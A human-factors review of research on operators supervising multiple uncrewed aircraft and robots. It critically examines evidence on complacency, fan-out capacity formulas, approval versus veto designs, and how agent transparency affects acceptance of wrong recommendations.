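If extra aircraft encourage complacency, operators should accept more of the automation's mistakes as the number rises. Dunlap and colleagues (2006) tested operators with four, six and eight uncrewed combat aircraft that proposed their own targets and routes. Operators could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* quotes Dunlap and colleagues' observation that operators in one experiment had become used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". These operators destroyed more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

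Operators clearly followed bad advice here, and Dunlap and colleagues limited their final design to four aircraft. But they attributed the operators' behavior to the proposals usually being correct, which would be equally true with four aircraft or eight. To attribute it to the number of aircraft, we would need to know that operators accepted a larger share of the wrong proposals when they had more aircraft, and that they had time to examine them.

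A heavier workload can also have the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues (2018) found that operators with a heavier task load neglected tasks and used the automation less. Accepting a recommendation in a simulator such as ALOA takes some effort, because the operator has to notice the task, open the picture and click. Busy operators have the most to gain from help, but they can't accept a recommendation if they never open the picture.

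Measuring dependence on automation as the share of all recommendations accepted can mislead a researcher when task load varies. In a hypothetical case, an operator receives 60 recommendations. Under a light load, the operator opens all 60 and accepts 54, or 90%. Under a heavy load, the same operator opens only 40 and accepts 38, which is 63% of all recommendations but 95% of those opened. The overloaded operator uses the automation less overall but may have become less critical of each recommendation. Task load also differs from the number of aircraft, since a supervisor of two aircraft in a crowded area may have more to do than a supervisor of six on quiet patrols.

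Levinthal and Wickens (2005, 2006) compared two and four aircraft, with aids prone to either false alarms or misses. Designs of this kind can test whether extra aircraft make people rely too much on the aid when it is silent or only overload them. If people rely too much on the aid, the harm from missed alerts should grow as aircraft are added, and should grow faster than any loss among people whose aid makes no errors. If people are only overloaded, performance should also fall with a perfect aid. False alarms add a further burden, because they multiply with the number of monitors. If each aircraft's monitor gives three false alarms an hour, they would interrupt the operator every 20 minutes on average with one aircraft and every five minutes with four.

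In *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, Prabhala and Gallimore (2004) kept the number of aircraft at three but reported their results in a form that would suit a comparison of aircraft numbers. Twelve volunteers had to identify targets as friendly or enemy in missions of just under six minutes. Each aircraft met six targets. In one condition the automation labelled the targets, in another participants identified them alone, and in a third participants could switch the automation on and off. The automation was right about either 50% or 75% of the targets.

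With the automation always on and 50% reliable, participants correctly identified 86.1% of targets when it was right and 85.2% when it was wrong. The 12 participants had 18 targets each, so the automation labeled 108 targets correctly and 108 incorrectly, and the difference in accuracy amounts to one target (93 versus 92). At this reliability, participants seem to have largely ignored the automation's labels. Prabhala and Gallimore suggest that participants may have trusted the automation too much when it was always on, because they did better when they could switch it off. But too much trust should have made them noticeably less accurate when the automation was wrong.

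People have good reason to do so when an aid is wrong half the time, so the result is weak evidence about better aids. The comparison between the two levels of reliability is also confounded, because the missions with the more reliable aid contained more enemy targets. Still, experiments with different numbers of aircraft need to separate performance when the automation was right from performance when it was wrong. If the gap between the two percentages widened from one target to 30 as the number of aircraft rose from three to eight, that would be good evidence that people were relying on the aid more.

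### Fan-out

Engineers have often estimated how many vehicles one person can handle, a number called fan-out. In work on ground robots, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a formula for fan-out based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance.

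Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time. In those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other aircraft for 15 seconds each, making five in total. The formula gives the same answer: 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

This formula assumes that aircraft never need help at the same moment and that the operator notices immediately when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to it. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but they count that delay as interaction time.

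Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Waiting time | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 ÷ 15 + 1 | 5 |
| 15 seconds | 60 ÷ 30 + 1 | 3 |
| 45 seconds | 60 ÷ 60 + 1 | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell used data from 12 people who each supervised four aircraft in MAUVE. They found that waiting reduced the predicted maximum by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. In the example above, about 12 seconds of waiting would produce a 36% reduction, and about 77 seconds would produce a 67% reduction. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many aircraft a person could actually control.

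Each aircraft takes 15 seconds of every 75, or 20% of the operator's time, so five aircraft would keep the operator busy without a break, even with no waiting. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, so the operator in the example should have three aircraft (60%) rather than four (80%).

Published estimates of how many aircraft one operator can supervise vary widely because researchers leave different amounts of work to the operator, so an estimate is of little use without a description of that work. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* gives about five aircraft for an attack on air defences, eight for munitions that coordinate their own search, and up to 12 for cruise missiles that fly themselves and need only a change of target. Chen and colleagues describe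 the same missile experiment as showing a limit of 16.

### Testing the formula with more robots

Cummings and Mitchell estimated capacity from people who always supervised four aircraft. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, varied the number of vehicles and compared the predictions with the observed results. In their experiment, 12 people directed simulated ground robots through a maze to collect objects. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying something in a sensor image. Each session lasted eight minutes, and any robot still in the maze at the end was lost.

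Participants had two, four, six or eight robots. They collected more objects as the number rose to six, but no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots when they had six or eight. The best number was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

Crandall and Cummings tried four prediction methods, and none gave this answer consistently. The simple fan-out formula predicted a higher capacity when the measurements came from people supervising more robots. Adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions steadier but too low.

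The simple formula failed partly because neglect time depended on the participants as well as the robots. People with a few robots used their spare time to change a robot's route when it seemed to be behaving oddly. With more robots, they left each one alone until it reached its goal. Longer journeys into the maze also increased neglect time.

In Moray and Inagaki's terms, some of the people with two robots may have been sceptical, checking and correcting more often than an ideal observer would. Adding robots could then have brought their checking closer to the ideal rate. They would have become complacent only if they left the robots alone for too long. Crandall and Cummings used a computer model to estimate which robot the participant should have dealt with at each moment, and found that participants chose that robot less often as the number of robots rose. This shows that people had trouble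 setting priorities, but it does not show whether they trusted the robots too much.

### Why capacity does not measure complacency

In the waiting-time formula, either 15 seconds in a queue or 15 seconds of inattention reduces the estimate in the example from five aircraft to three. An operator who is working as fast as possible can therefore have the same estimated capacity as one who is daydreaming.

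Cummings and Mitchell recorded delays from unnoticed problems separately from delays in a queue. The former averaged 264 seconds and the latter 35 seconds. They counted a problem as unnoticed when an aircraft needed attention and the participant was not doing any other task. Typically, the participant forgot to fire at a target, which left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area. Because the participants appeared to be idle, these delays look much more like complacency than queueing delays do.

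The time lost to unnoticed problems is not a measure of complacency. Cummings and Mitchell judged activity from the computer's records of mouse clicks and events, so a participant who was studying the map or thinking through a difficult plan could look idle. Unnoticed problems also took up more time when the mission required more re-planning. That could mean that busy participants lost track of some aircraft, but more re-planning also created more problems to overlook. Cummings and Mitchell say that a heavy workload can reduce situation awareness, as can boredom and complacency when there is little to do.

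Complacency can make an operator's capacity look larger than it is. Suppose each aircraft can be left unattended for 60 seconds, and a careful operator spends 15 seconds giving it a new route and five seconds checking that route. Interaction time is 20 seconds, so fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. An operator who skips the check has a fan-out of 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5, and appears more capable if the bad routes aren't discovered during the session. If a bad route leaves an aircraft waiting 45 seconds for someone to notice the problem, that operator's fan-out drops to 60 ÷ (15 + 45) + 1 = 2.

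Neglect time can mislead in the same way if researchers measure it by how long operators leave a vehicle alone. If a complacent operator ignores each aircraft for 90 seconds when it needs attention after 60, and the researcher does not count the extra 30 seconds as waiting, the formula gives 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7. Counting the delay as waiting gives 60 ÷ (15 + 30) + 1, or about 2.3.

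## Approving plans that the automation recommends

Under management by consent, the automation proposes a route, an assignment of aircraft to targets, or a schedule, and acts only if the operator approves. The operator could therefore, in principle, stop every bad plan. An operator who approves a plan without checking it saves a few seconds, but may lose far more time, or an aircraft, if the plan is bad.

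The operator can err by accepting a bad plan or by rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good plan often does less harm, because the operator falls back on a second-best plan or spends time making another. But operators have many more chances to make this mistake, since most of a useful planner's proposals are good. Operators can also ignore a proposal, and the aircraft then continue with the old plan.

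Experimenters measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by planting bad recommendations among good ones.

### Redirecting a missile

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested automated recommendations for a new version of the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, which controllers would be able to redirect in flight when a new target appeared. The controller has to choose which missile to divert, much as a supervisor of several aircraft chooses which one to send. Cummings also reported the experiment in a 2004 paper on automation bias.

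Sixty-four students at the University of Virginia did the task on paper. A printed table listed the missiles and targets, and gave the time left to redirect each missile that could reach the new target. Each student solved one problem with this table alone and another with a table that also had circles showing how the computer ranked three candidate missiles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because they had intelligence information that its algorithm could not take into account.

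Students decided faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong, but not significantly more accurately. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain plotted the numbers of right and wrong answers but did not state them, so the exact share of students who accepted the wrong missile is uncertain.

The students who received a wrong ranking also had a harder problem, because they had an extra piece of intelligence to consider. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same intelligence but no ranking. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose work Cummings and Guerlain discuss, included an unaided group in an experiment on how pilots handle in-flight icing. Pilots who received accurate advice did better than unaided pilots, and those who received wrong advice did worse.

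Each student in the missile experiment saw only one ranking, so they cannot have become careless after a run of good advice. If they followed the ranking uncritically, it was probably because they expected a computer to be right. Cummings and Guerlain decided that the Tomahawk software should find all the missiles that could reach a target but recommend none of them, leaving the choice to the controller.

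### Eighteen route changes for a convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, gave participants more recommendations and counted both how often they accepted wrong ones and how often they rejected correct ones. Sixty people, mostly students, each guided a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. In each of three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of which were wrong. Participants should therefore have rejected six of the 18 suggestions.

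To spot a wrong suggestion, participants had to check the map, which marked possible dangers on the original route, against messages from a commander who confirmed or ruled out those dangers. If the commander had reported an area clear, for example, the convoy did not need to avoid it. Meanwhile, participants watched camera pictures for threats and answered the commander's questions. Messages arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were for other units.

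One group of 20 saw only the recommendation to change the route. A second group of 20 also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The remaining 20 saw the reason and how many hours old the report was.

| | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and the report's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 (7%) | 1.10 (9%) | 0.75 (6%) |
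| Right decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Time to accept a wrong suggestion | 8.0 s | 6.1 s | 7.9 s |
| Time to reject a wrong suggestion | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

With the plainest display, participants accepted just over half of the wrong suggestions (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). Individuals differed widely, with six of the 20 participants in this group accepting all six wrong suggestions and two rejecting them all.

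This group accepted 93% of the good suggestions, so they were not choosing at random, although Wright and colleagues describe their performance on the wrong suggestions as no better than chance. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 right decisions, about two fewer than this group's average.

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, and the small rise in wrong rejections was not statistically significant. Adding the report's age undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity, since participants had to decide whether a four-hour-old report of fog still mattered. The group that made the best decisions also gave the agent the lowest average ratings for trust and usability.

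Wright and colleagues count every wrong acceptance as complacent behaviour, but there are other explanations. The simulation paused while participants made each decision, and those with the plainest display took about as long to accept a wrong suggestion as to reject one, so they do not seem to have clicked "accept" without thinking. Some may have missed or forgotten the commander's message. Because the study had no unaided group, we cannot tell how often that would have happened without the automation.

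The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance. Wright and colleagues told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original. As far as participants knew, an unnecessary detour would not endanger the convoy, but refusing a necessary one might.

In a second experiment, participants could see possible dangers on both routes. Giving them the agent's reasons had little effect on how often they accepted wrong recommendations, and differences between individuals mattered more. The reasons may have helped in the first experiment partly because participants had so little other information.

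### Choosing between Plan A and Plan B

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants choose between two complete plans for sending various uncrewed vehicles on missions. An agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice, and participants had to judge which was better from the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities.

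Every participant used three displays. One showed only the basic plans. A second added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a diagram whose wedges represented the factors behind the recommendation. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the results for Australia's defence research organisation in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*. The percentages below are calculated from the rates in that review.

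| | Basic plans | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | about 45% | 33% | 19% |
| Good recommendations rejected | about 24% | 13% | 11% |

Participants with the plainest display accepted nearly half the wrong recommendations, close to the 54% in the convoy experiment. But they also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones, so they were not simply deferring to the agent. Both errors became less common when participants could see the agent's reasoning. A general warning to be suspicious would probably have reduced wrong acceptances but increased wrong rejections.

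Showing information about uncertainty further reduced wrong acceptances, whereas showing the report's age had increased them in the convoy experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Mercado's display linked each uncertainty to a particular feature of the plan, such as speed. The extra information did not significantly change participants' response times or reported workload.

The information supporting the agent's recommendations in Mercado's displays was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. Real displays may not be as accurate. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the mistakes were in the information itself, and explanations did not stop people with the more reliable aid from accepting bad advice. If an explanation omits a thunderstorm, the operator has to find the storm on the map or in a weather report.

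Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied people who defended a base with help from an agent that managed a team of different vehicles. Bhaskara describes a 2016 study by Stowers and colleagues with a similar choice between two plans. Participants accepted good recommendations most often when they saw the agent's reasoning, its forecast of each plan's success and its uncertainties, and least often when they saw only the reasoning. However, they rated the display with uncertainties as the least usable. All three displays included the agent's reasoning, so the study has no equivalent of Mercado's plainest display. Bhaskara also notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the differences were statistically significant.

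### When an operator's approval improves decisions

Asking for approval increases the number of right decisions only if operators reject more bad plans than good ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommended plans are bad, and that operators make errors at the same rates as Mercado's participants. With the plainest display, they would reject 11 of the 20 bad plans but also about 19 of the 80 good ones. They would make 72 right decisions, compared with 80 if they accepted every plan. With the fullest display, they would reject 16 bad plans and about 9 good ones, and make 87 right decisions.

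Approval therefore gives more right decisions than accepting everything when:

error rate × share of bad plans rejected > (1 − error rate) × share of good plans rejected

The table applies this formula to the results of both experiments.

| Experiment and display | Approval helps if the share of wrong plans exceeds |
|---|---|
| Wright, recommendation only | 13% |
| Wright, with the reason | 10% |
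| Wright, with the reason and the report's age | 10% |
| Mercado, basic plans | 30% |
| Mercado, with reasoning | 16% |
| Mercado, with reasoning and uncertainty | 12% |

If 5% of the planner's recommendations were wrong, operators with these acceptance rates would make fewer correct decisions than someone who approved every plan. In practice, they would probably reject fewer good plans from such a reliable planner, but they might also accept more bad ones.

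The calculation also treats the two errors as equally harmful. If accepting a bad plan did ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, requiring approval with Mercado's plainest display would be worthwhile once about 4% of plans were wrong, instead of 30%. A designer might therefore require approval for a weapon release but not for a small change of route.

### Checking and trusting the route planner in ALOA

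Experiments with the Air Force's ALOA simulator produced evidence of both careful checking and complacency about routes. The first experiment compared three levels of routing automation, with participants supervising either one vehicle or three. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants took longer to complete the routing task when it was highly automated, because they spent time checking the imperfect aid's work.

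One would expect the opposite from complacent operators. It also means the automation did not save time on the task it was supposed to speed up. If planning a route by hand takes 20 seconds, while checking the computer's route takes 18 seconds and approving it takes five, the operator loses three seconds by using the computer. The checking may still have been worthwhile if bad routes were common or harmful enough.

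A later experiment gave participants more work and varied the route planner's reliability. Ruff and Calhoun say the data suggest complacency at the higher level of automation. For instance, participants missed an error the route planner made after a series of reliable trials. At the lower level, where participants made more selections themselves, the planner's reliability affected their performance less.

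Participants in that experiment only had to confirm the route's parameters, so even a conscientious operator could have approved a route that looked obviously wrong on the map. Operators who missed such an error may have done so because the check was inadequate, not because they skipped it.

In the later experiment, participants did better when allocation and routing were at similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set. For example, someone who has just let the computer allocate the targets might assume that it has also planned the routes.

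### Working with an automated planner at MIT

Each recommendation in the planted-error experiments was either right or wrong, but a planner that schedules several vehicles on a changing mission produces plans of varying quality. The operator may be able to improve even a fairly good one.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues studied this kind of planning in an MIT simulation called OPS-USERS. One person supervised two search aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat, all uncrewed. The vehicles searched for and tracked moving targets, while the operator identified the targets and approved missile launches.

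The vehicles divided tasks among themselves by a kind of auction, in which each bid according to how much a task would add to the value of its plan. They planned their search paths only four waypoints ahead, because longer paths would have taken too much computing. They could therefore leave a distant area unsearched even if targets were likely to be there. The operator could correct this by creating a search task in that area.

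When the planner had a new schedule, a button turned green. The operator could then open a screen that compared the new schedule with the current one, showing how many tasks each included and how much area the aircraft would search under each. The operator could accept the new schedule, keep the current one, or ask the planner to fit in particular tasks.

Thirty-one people each did three ten-minute sessions, with prompts to consider new schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine consistently did so, as the instructions required, and they changed about a third of the proposed schedules. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts and performed worse.

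The researchers compared the nine operators with one person who did 27 sessions, accepted every schedule and created no search tasks. The nine operators found up to 50% more targets, and over 20% more at every prompt rate. They also searched up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but had no significant advantage at 120 seconds. Human guidance did not measurably change how well the vehicles tracked targets or how many hostile targets they destroyed. For those tasks, the planner followed clear rules and could calculate faster than a person.

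The 50% figure is good evidence that some people can improve on this planner, but it does not apply to operators in general, because the comparison leaves out the 22 people who worked less well with the automation. The obedient operator also created no search tasks, so much of the nine operators' gain may have come from telling the vehicles where to look. The experiment does not show how much came from checking the schedules.

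Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, also varied the prompt rate across three levels, and their paper probably concerns the same participants. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed their own rapid re-plans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from performing at their best. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft, while people who played video games tended to collaborate more with the planner and perform better.

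These operators relied too little on the planner and intervened too much. Frequent re-planning could do harm even when each new schedule was reasonable. In the sessions with the obedient operator, the vehicles searched more area when the prompts were further apart. Cummings, How and colleagues suggest that this was because the vehicles searched when they had no other tasks, and had more time to do so when new tasks reached them less often.

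Operators may also reject a schedule because their goals differ from those the planner optimizes for. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the planner's goals during a mission. Operators could choose only one goal at a time in one version and could combine several in another. When they could combine goals, they changed the settings less often, had better situation awareness, and were more confident. Mission performance did not differ significantly between the versions.

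Clare and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft. The instructions emphasised the value of the targets and the length of the mission. By these two criteria, participants' plans were best when they could not change the automated planner's priorities. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered other factors, such as risk. An experimenter who scored plans only on the two criteria could count it as an error when an operator did slightly worse on one of them to keep an aircraft safe.

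### Time, cost and evidence

Under time pressure, an operator may approve new schedules without reading them or ignore the prompts to consider them. Suppose comparing two schedules takes 12 seconds. The comparisons take 10% of the operator's time if a prompt appears every 120 seconds, and 40% if one appears every 30 seconds. In the MIT experiment, many people did not respond to the prompts, although the nine who did were busy only 44% of the time on average.

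However, operators can over-accept recommendations even without time pressure. Participants in the convoy experiment accepted 54% of wrong suggestions with the plainest display, even though the simulation waited for their decision. They could still have been short of attention earlier, when the commander's messages arrived.

Checking every plan is harder to justify when bad plans are rare. A third of the convoy suggestions were wrong, so a check that always caught them would have been worthwhile if accepting a wrong one was more than three times as bad as having to check. With a planner that is wrong once in 100 plans, accepting a wrong one would have to be more than 100 times as bad. Spending 18 seconds on every route may therefore be sensible with the unreliable planner but excessive with the reliable one.

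Designers can make checks easier by showing the operator the evidence that bears on the decision, but a summary can leave out too much. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe preliminary results from military personnel who used two displays to match missiles to missions. The personnel generally found that a detailed table took too much work, but that a graphical summary did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

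A useful display for an operator approving a route might show the threat areas beside the proposed path, mark any that the planner did not consider, and give the reason for the change. The operator could then check the route at a glance. But if the planner and the display use the same incomplete list of threats, even a careful operator will approve a route through a threat missing from the list.

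## Automation that acts unless the operator vetoes it

Under management by exception, unlike management by consent, doing nothing counts as approval, so an operator who has stopped paying attention approves everything.

Management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it, should invite complacency. Under management by consent, the operator has to respond to every action, so they probably give each one at least a glance. Under management by exception, the operator saves effort by leaving the automation alone, and nothing goes wrong as long as the automation is right. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, this experience leads people to check less and less.

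A veto design lets more bad actions through even if the operator is just as careful. Suppose the automation proposes 100 actions, five of them bad. The operator looks at 80% of the proposals in time, recognises 90% of the bad ones they look at, and never rejects a good one.

| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions carried out | 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.4 |
| Good actions held up because the operator did not respond | 95 × 0.2 = 19 | 0 |

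Automation that acts unless vetoed allows one more bad action but avoids 19 delays, so it is the better design unless a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as a delay. Firing at the wrong target almost certainly would do that much harm, though photographing the wrong field might not.

To show that automation that acts unless vetoed causes complacency, an experimenter would have to find that operators examine fewer proposals, or examine them less carefully, than when the automation needs their approval to act. The computer's log cannot show this by itself, because it records no veto whether the operator examined an action and agreed with it or never saw it.

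### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell concluded in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a veto had made people complacent. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment more fully.

The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, with an average age of 26. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft other than remote-controlled planes. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four aircraft in MAUVE for two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used each version of the schedule display: manual, passive, active and super-active.

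In the super-active version, which armed and fired the weapons itself, a box with a countdown gave participants up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Each session had 19 targets, so a participant could see 38 of these boxes in half an hour, and almost none of them needed a response.

Participants had to prevent strikes on cancelled targets, which did not result from a fault in the automation. Occasionally, a red message in the chat window, accompanied by a sound, cancelled a target, but the computer kept following the old plan until the participant changed it. Participants with the super-active version could veto the strike or remove the target from the aircraft's plan. Those with the other versions armed and fired the weapons themselves, so they only had to refrain from firing. The quieter session nominally had two cancellations and the busier one had three, although a participant whose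 aircraft never reached a cancelled target could not destroy it by mistake.

Participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session (*p* = 0.034 for the difference between sessions). The super-active group otherwise did well. In the busier session it scored significantly higher than the active group, and its aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention. But in their later work on capacity, Cummings and Mitchell estimated that lost awareness reduced the number of aircraft a person could handle with this version by 36%.

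The super-active group also had the best ratings for understanding what was happening, yet it destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell took this as a sign of complacency because participants were content to let the computer fire without checking its actions against the updated orders. They suggested that management by exception might be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for lower-risk work such as reconnaissance.

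### A difference of one target

The difference between the four versions was nowhere near statistically significant (*p* = 0.878). The summary statistics that Mitchell and colleagues published also make it possible to work out how the errors were divided. Across the 24 sessions, the average was 0.333 errors, the standard deviation was 0.565 and the maximum was two. That means six sessions had one error, one session had two, and 17 had none. In the busier session, the manual group made the most errors, and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. Only one division of the errors fits all of this:

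| Version | Wrong targets destroyed in the busier session |
|---|---|
| Manual | 3 |
| Passive | 1 |
| Active | 1 |
| Super-active | 2 |

The eighth error, in the quieter session, came from either the passive or the active group.

The passive version is the best comparison for the veto because it had the same timeline but left the firing to the participant. In the busier session, the super-active group destroyed one more wrong target than the passive group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

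The experiment had three people in each group, so it was very unlikely to settle the question. Even if all three super-active participants had destroyed a wrong target and none of the passive participants had, an exact two-sided test would have given *p* = 0.10.

The manual group's errors are also hard to explain by complacency. These participants had no automation to fire for them, so they had to arm and fire at a cancelled target themselves, yet they made the most errors. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to a heavy workload, a habitual pattern of scanning the screens, and the short time between a cancellation and the planned strike, which was the same for the super-active group.

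The super-active group usually intervened. Its three members correctly cancelled 13 strikes and made two errors, which add up to the nominal total of 15, or five cancellations each. They therefore seem to have stopped about 87% of the wrong strikes.

Participants used the veto box for only five of the 13 cancellations. For the other eight, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues saw this as evidence that participants understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes, but still called them complacent. They suggested that participants regarded re-planning as their own job and firing as the computer's. That is possible, but people who cancel a strike by removing the target have still checked the orders.

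Some participants may have missed the cancellation messages. The manual and super-active groups took longer than the other two to answer questions in the chat window, and they made the most errors in the busier session. Since cancellations arrived in the same window, both groups may have been slower to notice them. Complacency could explain this in the super-active group, but not in the manual group.

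The evidence for a contrast between good awareness and bad decisions is also weak. *Operator Scheduling Strategies* attributes the awareness scores to participants' answers in the chat window. But Mitchell and colleagues, who report the same *p* values, say they replaced those answers with ratings based on the experimenters' observations because the two didn't match.

The rating for understanding current events depended on how often an aircraft took repeated hits in a threat area without the participant stepping in, and on how long aircraft loitered at missed or removed targets. If an aircraft fires automatically, an operator who forgets to fire will not leave it loitering. The super-active version could therefore have raised this rating even if its participants paid no more attention than the others.

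*Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies*, Mitchell's 2005 master's thesis on the same experiment, says in its abstract that more catastrophic events occurred under management by exception. The summary of the report by Mitchell and colleagues makes the same claim and describes the events as the destruction of friendly targets. This wording is much stronger than the results justify. The errors involved targets that commanders had removed from the plan, and the manual group made more of them. They were not scored as catastrophes either, since the penalty for destroying a wrong target was 45 points, the value of an average target.

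In the experiment, participants with a veto sometimes failed to use it when they should have. The results cannot show that the veto made them check less, because the researchers did not record whether participants looked at the boxes, and the error counts are too small to compare the groups.

### Routine work and failures

Many researchers expect automation that acts unless vetoed to cause trouble because they think that, in general, the more automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

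A 2014 meta-analysis tested the idea with 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions twice, once by how much the automation did and once by how well people performed. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the amount of automation |
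|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after the automation broke down. The correlations show how consistent this pattern was, but not how large the effects were. A correlation of −1 could mean that people took half a second longer to respond or that they missed half the failures. Three of the nine experiments that tested breakdowns found that the amount of automation had no effect on performance afterwards.

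The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only helps people understand a situation with automation that also selects or carries out an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the −0.90 figure seems to come from only two of the experiments, including the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

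This result gives designers a reason to be careful about automating decisions, but it does not help them choose between consent and exception, because the automation selects an action under both. The two differ in what happens when the operator stays silent. The MAUVE experiment, one of the six, did not support the trade-off. In that experiment, the amount of automation had zero correlation with both routine performance and situation awareness.

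Taking over after a breakdown also differs from using a veto because the operator has to do the automation's work by hand and may be out of practice. In MAUVE, the automation kept working, and the participant only had to notice that one of its actions was wrong and stop it. Poor performance after a breakdown can come from lost skill as well as from too little checking, so it is not a direct measure of complacency.

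Researchers funded by NASA have since built the lumberjack effect into computer models of operators. One model predicts how well people supervising a robotic arm will notice it going off course. In an experiment with 36 highly trained participants, more automation improved their routine control of the arm and reduced their workload, but made them worse at detecting and handling failures.

The model's predictions for failures had a correlation of 0.97 with the results, but this compares only three conditions. With three points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. The experiment is better evidence for the trade-off than the model's close fit, although Jamieson and Skraaning have questioned whether the trade-off holds in complex working environments.

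### Testing a veto with several aircraft

Other experiments with uncrewed aircraft give only limited support to the idea that people are less careful when automation acts unless they veto it. Participants in Ruff and colleagues' 2002 experiment caught more of an aid's false alarms when it needed their consent to act than when they could only veto it. But Cummings and Mitchell note that requiring consent had no overall advantage in a later study from the same laboratory.

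Some evidence also supports leaving weapon release to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept final control over the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, and the study recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release. A veto falls between partial and full automation, so the result does not show how well people would use one.

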